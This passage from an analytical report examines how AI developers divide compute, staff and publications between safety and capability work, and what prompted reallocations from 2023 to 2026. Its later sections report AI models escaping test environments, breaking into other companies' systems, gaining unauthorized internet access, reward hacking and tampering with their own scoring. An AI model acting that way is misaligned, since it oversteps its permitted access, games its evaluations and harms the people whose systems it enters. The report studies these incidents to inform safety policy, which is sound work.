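The threshold claim is about people who change their spending because their beliefs change. Hurlstone and colleagues tested something similar by unexpectedly giving some groups new information about the target halfway through. One set of groups learned that the target was between $108 and $132, and their payments jumped in the next round. Seven of these ten groups went on to raise $120, up from three in ten, but with so few groups the improvement could be chance. A vaguer warning, that the target was between $84 and $156, made little difference.

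*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £20 in total, and could pay up to four per round toward a group target. Some groups started out believing that the target was between 50 and 150 tokens. After five of the ten rounds, they learned that it was much higher than they had expected.

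| What groups knew about the target | Groups that raised 150 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64% |
| Between 100 and 200 from the start | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

After the news, groups contributed much more than before, and more than groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 all along. Yet they were not significantly more likely to raise 150 tokens, partly because the rules capped contributions in each round. A group that had raised 50 tokens by halfway, on course for 100, could reach 150 only if all five players contributed the maximum in every remaining round. Alignment research has similar limits, since a developer can increase its budget in a week but cannot train experienced researchers that quickly.

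This result is the closest any of these experiments comes to the sudden rise in spending that the threshold claim predicts. But the news changed how much the players needed to pay, not how much time they had, so it differs from a developer learning that transformative AI is three years away instead of ten.

Two other results from this experiment complicate the earlier ones. Every group reached a known target of 100 tokens, but more than a third failed to reach a known target of 150, so knowing the target was not enough when it was expensive to reach. Uncertainty also does not always undermine cooperation, since a target range of 50 to 150 did not significantly reduce payments compared with a known target of 100.

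### From players to developers

These experiments are good at showing the direction of an effect. When only the description of the target differs between randomly assigned groups, a difference in payments larger than chance must come from that description. The experiments are less informative about the size of the effect, which depends on the stakes. In the four-lab example, each lab would expect to lose $100 billion if nobody did any research. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's rule, it would keep paying its share as long as it expected the others to pay theirs, even if the amount needed could lie anywhere in a range $100 billion wide. Whether real uncertainty about alignment is too great for cooperation therefore depends on how it compares with what developers stand to lose, and nobody has measured either.

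The players also decided alone, within minutes, and knew the rules and one another's payments. A developer's budget is set by executives and a board who answer to investors, revise their plans over years and see little of what rivals spend. They may not agree that there is a danger. Boards might cooperate more than students because they deal with the same few rivals for years and can sign contracts, but they might cooperate less because they can hide what they do. Developers face a choice that combines a race with a shared fund, and no experiment described here tests that combination.

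With those limits, the experiments only partly support the threshold claim. Knowing the deadline did not make groups wait and then pay in a rush, and uncertainty about it made them pay sooner. Precise information about how much was needed raised payments sharply. If developers behave similarly, a shorter timeline alone would not make alignment spending jump. A jump would be more likely if, as transformative AI approached, developers also learned which research would work and how much of it was necessary, for instance because they had more capable systems to study.

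## Compute, staff and papers: how much developers devote to safety

In many of the laboratory games, players could see what everyone else had paid. AI developers disclose much less about their spending on safety, so outsiders try to estimate it from compute, staff numbers and publications. Because all three measures cover safety research as a whole, they give only a rough idea of how much goes to alignment research and a poor idea of how much goes to long-horizon alignment work.

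### One week of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), the company tracks compute because the way a developer allocates it shows where the developer concentrates its efforts. Outsiders can also verify compute allocation more easily than most other inputs, which would matter if developers ever agreed to slow down.

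Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Infobae, The Indian Express, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and a Reuters report on KSL.com describe it as safety's share of the compute for research that AI itself carries out. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all R&D compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work.

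Reuters is very probably right that the figures measure the share devoted to safety. It reports that Anthropic called them conservative because it counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. That rule would lower a safety share but would not affect a measure of how much research AI drives. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of compute went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This is also consistent with Reuters's account, although monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

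If 12 percent is a safety share, safety must have received less than 6 percent of the compute for research that people led. For example, if AI drove a fifth of R&D compute, safety's share of the rest was 4.5 percent. One possible reason is that people still direct the largest training runs, which use many chips and mostly count as capability work.

The 6 percent excludes chips used to serve customers. Serving accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so safety's share of all compute was probably 4 or 5 percent, close to the 5 percent in Gan's reference case. But the labs in that case use nearly half of their chips to serve customers, so safety gets 9 percent of their research compute, compared with 6 percent at Anthropic.

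Six percent of Anthropic's R&D compute is a lot of money. Epoch AI put the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If 70 percent of that went to AI R&D, and the July week was typical, safety work used about $420 million of compute in three months. In all of 2025, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure. Even if safety work had used 12 percent of R&D compute that year, with the same 70 percent going to R&D, it would have used only about $620 million of compute in the full year.

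The estimate could depend most on how Anthropic classified work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose that another 10 percent of R&D compute served both equally. Counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16 percent. Anthropic's rule makes exaggeration harder, but a company with a different rule could report more than twice the share for the same work.

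A single week is also a small sample, because training runs start and stop. Suppose safety experiments use 6 of every 100 research chips, and a training run using 40 of the others ends. If those 40 chips then go to customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 10 percent with no additional safety experiments. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish comparable measurements regularly, which would help with this problem, but that no standard method exists yet. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, and expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on the pace of development.

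Long-horizon alignment research probably received well under 6 percent of the compute. Testing a model before release is not long-horizon research. Interpretability could be, but Lindsey's team at Anthropic had by then shifted substantially towards work that would help within 18 months. The small share doesn't mean Anthropic neglected long-horizon research to the same degree, because Infobae notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, and Business Today that some of it relies more on human expertise. A company could double its spending on theory such as agent foundations without visibly changing the share of compute that goes to safety.

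### What Anthropic told investors

In September 2026, Reuters reviewed a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. According to The Indian Express's summary of the draft, Anthropic lists operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, more than half of them for compute and infrastructure, but does not disclose what it spent on safety research. It warns that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

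Money seems to be the least scarce of these. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read closely the version that Anthropic made public in October, points out on the blog thezvi that the company had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it at the end of June. But Anthropic expects the availability of compute to be the main limit on future demand for advanced AI. If customers would pay for every chip the company can get, a safety experiment costs it the revenue that the chips used would have earned, which can be well above what it pays to rent them.

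Safety's share of compute could change quickly. Anthropic has at least $518 billion in future commitments for compute and infrastructure, about 80 percent of which either cannot be cancelled or must be paid for regardless of how much capacity it uses. If demand were lower than expected, Anthropic would have spare chips it had to pay for anyway, and using them for safety research would cost almost nothing extra. Safety's share might then rise for reasons unrelated to timelines or danger.

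The draft also describes the pressure to race from a competing company's point of view. Anthropic says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, because new models bring in usage and revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic goes further in the public version, where its core business plan is for AI to improve itself and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

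None of this is strong evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The risk factors in Anthropic's draft fill roughly 80 of its 261 pages. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warning about unclear returns fits the models of shared benefit, but Anthropic would probably have included a similar one about any research that doesn't lead directly to a product.

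Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters after the sale, and the company acknowledges that they may make decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. If the founders want to pay for research with no clear return, new shareholders will find it hard to stop them. So if Anthropic's safety budget is small, pressure from those shareholders would be a weak explanation, though competition for customers and chips could still be a strong one.

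### Counting people

Staff numbers should be a better measure than compute for research that needs few chips. For a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in March 2026, the columnist asked the leading AI companies how many people they employed on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to find out.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic employed 119 of them. Glass.ai estimated that the four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so the safety staff it identified made up at most 3.4 percent of the total.

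OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a figure of its own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people there whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. xAI did not respond.

The companies have a point, since many engineers do not describe their work in public and someone who spends half the week on safety is hard to place in a count of full-time staff. But Glass.ai also made choices that raised the number. It counted people with vague job titles, safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounty schemes, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and need not be employees. Its definition of safety covered security and protecting users' mental health as well as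 alignment.

Even if Glass.ai found only one in three of the people who work on safety, they would still make up only about 10 percent of the workforce, or 1,100 people. The choice of denominator matters about as much, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half of them worked in research and engineering, the 373 safety staff would be nearly 7 percent of that half, which is close to safety's share of research compute at Anthropic. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two figures cover different companies and different kinds of work.

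The columnist sees a disturbing imbalance and adds that one person was the main author of the long document that sets out how Claude should behave. But small teams sometimes do important work. The columnist also notes that a core team of roughly a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein research behind Demis Hassabis's Nobel Prize. A head count can show that a company gives safety a low priority, but not that it makes little progress on safety.

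The count is only a loose upper limit on the number of people doing long-horizon work, because it includes people who secure a company's servers as well as people who study how to align superhuman systems. If a quarter of the 373 worked mainly on long-horizon alignment, which is a guess, that would be about 93 people across four of the world's leading AI companies. With so few people, one resignation or one new team would be a noticeable change.

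### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the few public sources that allow a comparison including Chinese developers. Seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades cover practices such as testing and transparency, not budgets.

Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

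The category closest to long-horizon alignment is "existential safety", which covers each company's strategy for extreme risks, internal monitoring and controls, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Even the companies that do best overall do badly here. The grades do not show how much of the problem is a lack of research, because a company could fund a great deal of it and still have no convincing strategy.

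The institute came closest to assessing resources when it found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It also found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. However, outsiders can't easily tell secrecy from neglect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the experts may have given the others lower marks partly because they didn't respond. Neglect is the more likely explanation, though unproven, because a company proud of its safety research would have good reason to answer.

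### Counting publications

Papers and blog posts are easier to find than staff lists. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) draws on 59 OpenAI blog posts since 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts since 2021, and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which starts in 2023. All three samples end in 2025.

Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probabilities that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research only if its safety probability rounded up to 1, then fitted a curve to each company's results to estimate how the safety share of its publications changed over time.

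The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, who had expected the data to match Anthropic's reputation as the company that does the most for safety. Finke concluded that people judging by recent output alone might now rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The data are too sparse to rank the companies with much confidence. Finke's 90 percent confidence intervals for them overlap or nearly do. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so one post typically changes its annual safety share by about 17 percentage points. Rounding adds further error. If the model gave each of ten titles a 45 percent chance of being about safety, Finke's method would count none of them as safety publications, although the model's estimates imply four or five.

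Finke also points out that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. DeepMind's index probably reflects how its researchers spend their time better than the blogs do. Anthropic's falling share may only mean that the teams behind its coding products now post more.

Commenters on a cross-post of Finke's study found larger problems. Much of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog. Finke had missed it and agreed to add it in a new version. Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models and is free to publish it, which lowers its safety share. One commenter argued that the question cannot be answered from public data, because companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, though Finke had expected them to publish successful results after about six months.

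The commenter's objection is serious, because selective publication can make safety's share of a company's papers very different from its share of the research. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 47 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. Casper and colleagues describe incentives for companies to publish this way, since they lose little by sharing safety findings and could lose a lot by sharing capability findings.

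Trends have the same weakness. Finke suggests that OpenAI's rising share is what one would expect from a rational company whose models are becoming more powerful. But the share would also rise if OpenAI did the same research as before and published less of its capabilities work. Titles are even less help with long-horizon work, because they often give a project's subject without indicating when its results might be useful.

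### Proposed minimum shares

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. In 2023 OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team that lasted less than a year. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below both numbers, but it isn't directly comparable with Bengio's figure, which is a share of the whole R&D budget, not only compute.

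Spending on people probably doesn't make up the difference. If compute takes 60 percent of an R&D budget and safety gets 6 percent of that compute, safety compute is 3.6 percent of the budget. To bring safety to a third of the budget, the company would have to devote about three quarters of its non-compute R&D spending to it, including most of its researchers' salaries. The staff estimates give no evidence that any company is close to this. Counting work that serves both purposes as safety would narrow the gap, but probably still leave it large.

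A third of Anthropic's R&D compute would have cost about $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on the same assumptions as before. Safety researchers may not have been able to use that much well. Their work usually needs fewer chips than training does, and experienced people are hard to hire quickly. AI agents may loosen this limit, because a company can run more of them if it has the compute. Safety's higher share of AI-driven research at Anthropic is some evidence that this has begun.

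Neither Jones's model nor Gan's implies that a third, or any other particular share of a developer's budget, is the right amount.

A minimum that applied to every developer would reduce free-riding, because no company could cut its own research and rely on its rivals'. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving resources for safety as one way to use compute figures. But a binding minimum would also change how companies classify their research. Anthropic loses little by classifying mixed work as capability research while nothing depends on the result. If it had to reach 33 percent, it would have a strong incentive to classify that work as safety research.

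A required minimum for safety spending might do little for long-horizon research, even if every company counted its spending honestly. A company that has to spend more on safety will first choose projects that also improve its products, such as better training from human feedback, or that help it get the next model ready for release. A rule to protect long-horizon work would have to reserve part of the money for it, and someone would have to decide which projects qualify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on describing a model's internal states would be hard to classify because it was useful almost immediately.

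| Measure | Value | Date | Source | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety share of Anthropic's AI R&D compute | About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, in Infobae | Too low if mixed work is common, because it counts as capability research |
| Safety share of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven R&D | About 12%, on the likelier reading | Same week | Anthropic, in the Reuters report | Same as above |
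| Anthropic's safety spending in dollars | Not in the draft prospectus | September 2026 | Reuters, in The Indian Express | Anthropic wrote the document for investors |
| Full-time safety staff at four companies | 373 of more than 11,000 | March 2026 | Glass.ai, in Mint | Misses staff without public profiles, but uses a wide definition of safety |
| Safety share of publications | Rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, falling at Anthropic | Up to 2025 | Finke | Companies publish little of their capability research, and Anthropic's alignment blog is missing |

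## Reallocations from 2023 to 2026: timelines, incidents and other triggers

Occasions when a developer visibly moved staff or compute, or promised to, are better evidence of what makes it change its spending than a head count or a single week of compute figures, which can't show the cause. Nearly all the known cases are at OpenAI and Anthropic, and most date from 2026.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

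In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to date, and said the work was urgent because superintelligence could arrive within the decade. There had been no accident, but the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 over the previous eight months had made people far more worried about AI.

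The pledge is what the threshold claim predicts, but Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled it and that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account and said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

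The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the amount of compute, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added more. If the pledge meant a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, and its stock then tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20 percent to under 7 percent after one year and under 1 percent after three.

OpenAI's leaders do not seem to have become less convinced that powerful AI was coming. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, that results in mid-2023 persuaded him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. So a short timeline was enough for OpenAI to make a promise, but not enough to stop other work from taking the team's compute.

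### Short timelines and other priorities

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held short timelines well before the company's large reallocations. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, he thought in mid-2025 that AI could transform society as early as 2026 and almost certainly would before 2030. The article also reports that in February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Despite pressure from rivals' launches, Amodei delayed the release for almost a week of tests, and the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. The delay addressed a specific worry about one model and did not create a new research budget.

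In January 2026, Amodei argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The next month, Anthropic weakened its main safety commitment, which was to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This changed a rule rather than a budget, but a company whose short timeline was pushing it to put safety first would be unlikely to make such a change.

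OpenAI was under similar pressure. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

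OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects on long-horizon questions beyond any single product. Neither side gave figures, and both could be right. The employees were complaining that OpenAI neglected research on anything other than language models, but Chen was describing a research plan leading to an automated AI researcher, which could include a great deal of work on language models.

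Most of the disputed research was meant to make AI more capable, so the episode provides little direct evidence about alignment spending. Of the departures named in the article, Andrea Vallone's was the closest to safety work, but her task was to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, a problem with an existing product. The episode does show that a rival's success can divert resources from slow projects within a few months.

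### Anthropic's move to security in spring 2026

Anthropic's first large transfer of staff in 2026 began in April, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

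An outside count the month before had found 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic, so the April transfer was large, but it was temporary and meant mainly to keep attackers out of the company's systems. Anthropic said it made the transfer because its new model, Claude Mythos, was already valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because employees were already using autonomous agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle.

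Anthropic also found problems in how it trained its models. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. This was alignment work on current models rather than long-horizon research.

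Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the 150 engineers among the changes Anthropic made after the summer's incidents. Their transfer was not a response to those incidents, though the date it was announced, 31 August, makes it look like one.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

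Eleven days later, OpenAI set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other jobs involving Astra could not resume until they met stricter security requirements, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure systems first.

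OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used compute equal to about 20 percent of the monitored inference compute, meaning the compute used to run trained models rather than train them. The monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol used tools, and all inference in which Astra used tools. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the 20 percent is not a share of all the company's internal inference. If monitored inference took up 30 percent of a developer's research compute, for example, monitoring it would use compute equal to 6 percent of the research total, which is still about as much as Anthropic's entire safety share in July.

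The overhead matches the number in the 2023 pledge by coincidence. One OpenAI employee, quoted on the blog thezvi, joked that the company had now achieved superalignment. The pledge was for research on systems that did not yet exist, while the overhead comes from monitoring current ones.

Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research as well as to monitoring, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports an increase in compute for understanding how models reason and act. OpenAI's August post gives a figure only for monitoring, so it does not show how much more compute research received.

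OpenAI explained these measures in different ways. In its August post, it cited the incident and the Astra results, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. The same day, it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). In September, OpenAI described the pause as a commitment it had put into action after the incident. Altman gave another reason, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

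OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model used a flaw in the company's network isolation to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases.

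Not every change at OpenAI went in this direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a restructuring that took place while the company prepared to list its shares and cut side projects. Splitting up a team doesn't necessarily mean fewer people do its work, but it makes their number harder to check.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic had its own incidents in the summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In response, it paused some of these tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it added monitoring. On 19 August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had slowed part of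 its work.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then argued for going further and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. He worried that a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

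On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as first steps towards rules he would like to see in law.

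Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. Safety, alignment and security researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use. This gives them a head start, which could matter more as AI does more of the research.

This case comes closest to the ideal evidence for the threshold claim, in which a shorter timeline leads a company to act without any accident or windfall. Amodei believed that progress had sped up, and an outside estimate supported him. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But one of his two reasons in September was an incident. Anthropic also had a windfall, raising $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days before the announcement,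 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Incidents without a known reallocation

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

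Neither company is known to have responded by moving staff or compute to safety on a comparable scale, though either may have done so without announcing it. Google DeepMind's best-known change in alignment research came in 2025, before these incidents, when its interpretability team turned towards more practical work.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What moved | What the company or its leaders said about timelines | What had just happened |
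| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date, promised but reportedly never delivered | Superintelligence could arrive this decade | Success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| OpenAI, reported February 2026 | Unknown amount, from experimental research to ChatGPT; Chen disputes this | Research plan leads to an automated researcher | Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 150 product engineers and some researchers, temporarily, to security and related work | World-transforming AI could be two years away (January) | Mythos and wide use of agents increased the company's exposure to attack |
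| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two-week training pause; largest run on hold; monitoring overhead of about 20% | Internal research is progressing rapidly | Hugging Face incident; Astra's cyber results |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Several weeks' pause of higher-risk training environments | AI has advanced much faster since the summer (September) | Its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11-day pause for its most capable models | AI will increasingly drive its own development in the next few years | Research model gained limited internet access |
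| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay of at least six weeks; more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security | AI could soon build its successors without human help | Stock market debut; no new incident cited |

Timelines were short in every row, so they alone can't explain when resources moved, or why resources sometimes moved away from safety. It is also hard to find a value of *N*, the number of years in the threshold claim, that fits Anthropic. In mid-2025, Amodei's earliest date for a transformation of society was about a year away, and no large shift to alignment followed. In January 2026 it was two years away, and the company loosened its pause commitment a month later. These were loose remarks about somewhat different things, and his private estimate may have fallen sharply in the summer. Still, a threshold that fits this record would have to be very short, or depend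 on something other than his earliest date.

Incidents fit the timing of the reallocations much better. Both of OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's August pause came within weeks of an incident. But Google and Meta had incidents without any known reallocation, and Anthropic moved 150 engineers in April without an incident. Publicity might explain part of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and their incidents were in the news for weeks.

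### Staff, regulators, investors and rivals

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in the summer asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The letter can't be the whole explanation, because employees at all four companies signed it but only two are known to have paused training. The incidents had also helped prompt the letter, so any effect it had was partly due to them.

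The best-known resignations came too late to explain what happened in August, though they may have influenced Anthropic's decision in November. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned on social media that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", PBS reported. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. In 2024, Leike's resignation did not save his team. A resignation probably has more effect when other employees, investors and the public are already alarmed.

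No law forced any of these changes, but governments were involved. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra. A company might also act early hoping to influence the rules that follow. Amodei's second essay combines the delay with a proposal for legislation, which fits that motive but also fits a sincere wish to show that the rules are practical.

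Public listings could make developers more or less willing to slow down. Heath expected a strong market reaction if a publicly traded company did what OpenAI had done in August. When Anthropic announced a delay in November, its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's price change can have many causes, but investors clearly did not punish the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei first called for a slower industry. A leader has less to fear if everyone slows down together. That argument applies less well to the November delay, which Anthropic imposed on itself while its American rivals were, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart.

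Rivals influenced these decisions in both directions. Competition helps explain OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT and Anthropic's weaker pause policy. But after Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually then become more interested in it. This could work for practices recruits can see, such as outside evaluation, but it gives companies a weaker reason to fund slow theoretical research that few applicants would know about.

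### Danger in the models they already have

The 2026 safety cases best fit a pattern in which developers move resources when their current models look dangerous or have become hard to use safely. An accident can prompt this, but so can an alarming test result or a backlog of broken training environments. This kind of trigger is closer to the four-lab model's threshold, which was a level of perceived danger, than to one measured in years.

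It also gives companies a selfish reason to act. One commentator quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, called OpenAI a "rational microeconomic actor", because no company wants models that attack its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz mostly agrees that OpenAI had little choice. He concludes that the whole industry had invested so little in alignment that the neglect was hurting its profits. If that is right, free-riding was not much of an obstacle in August, because OpenAI stood to gain most of the benefit from fixing its own models.

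Amodei offers a further explanation, which is that research opportunities have improved. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying the 2023 models to learning about human psychology from bacteria, and describes current models as a nearly endless source of insight.

An experiment at Anthropic illustrates his point. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulated security tests. Researchers could not have run this experiment in 2023, when no model could carry out such long sequences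 of actions.

### How little went to long-horizon research

Much of the new effort went to security, monitoring and the behaviour of current models. The April transfer at Anthropic was mostly for security. OpenAI's only published figure is for monitoring. Its August post lists alignment work on problems in systems it was about to release, including better detection of unsafe behaviour during training, more honest reporting by models, and fewer opportunities for reward hacking.

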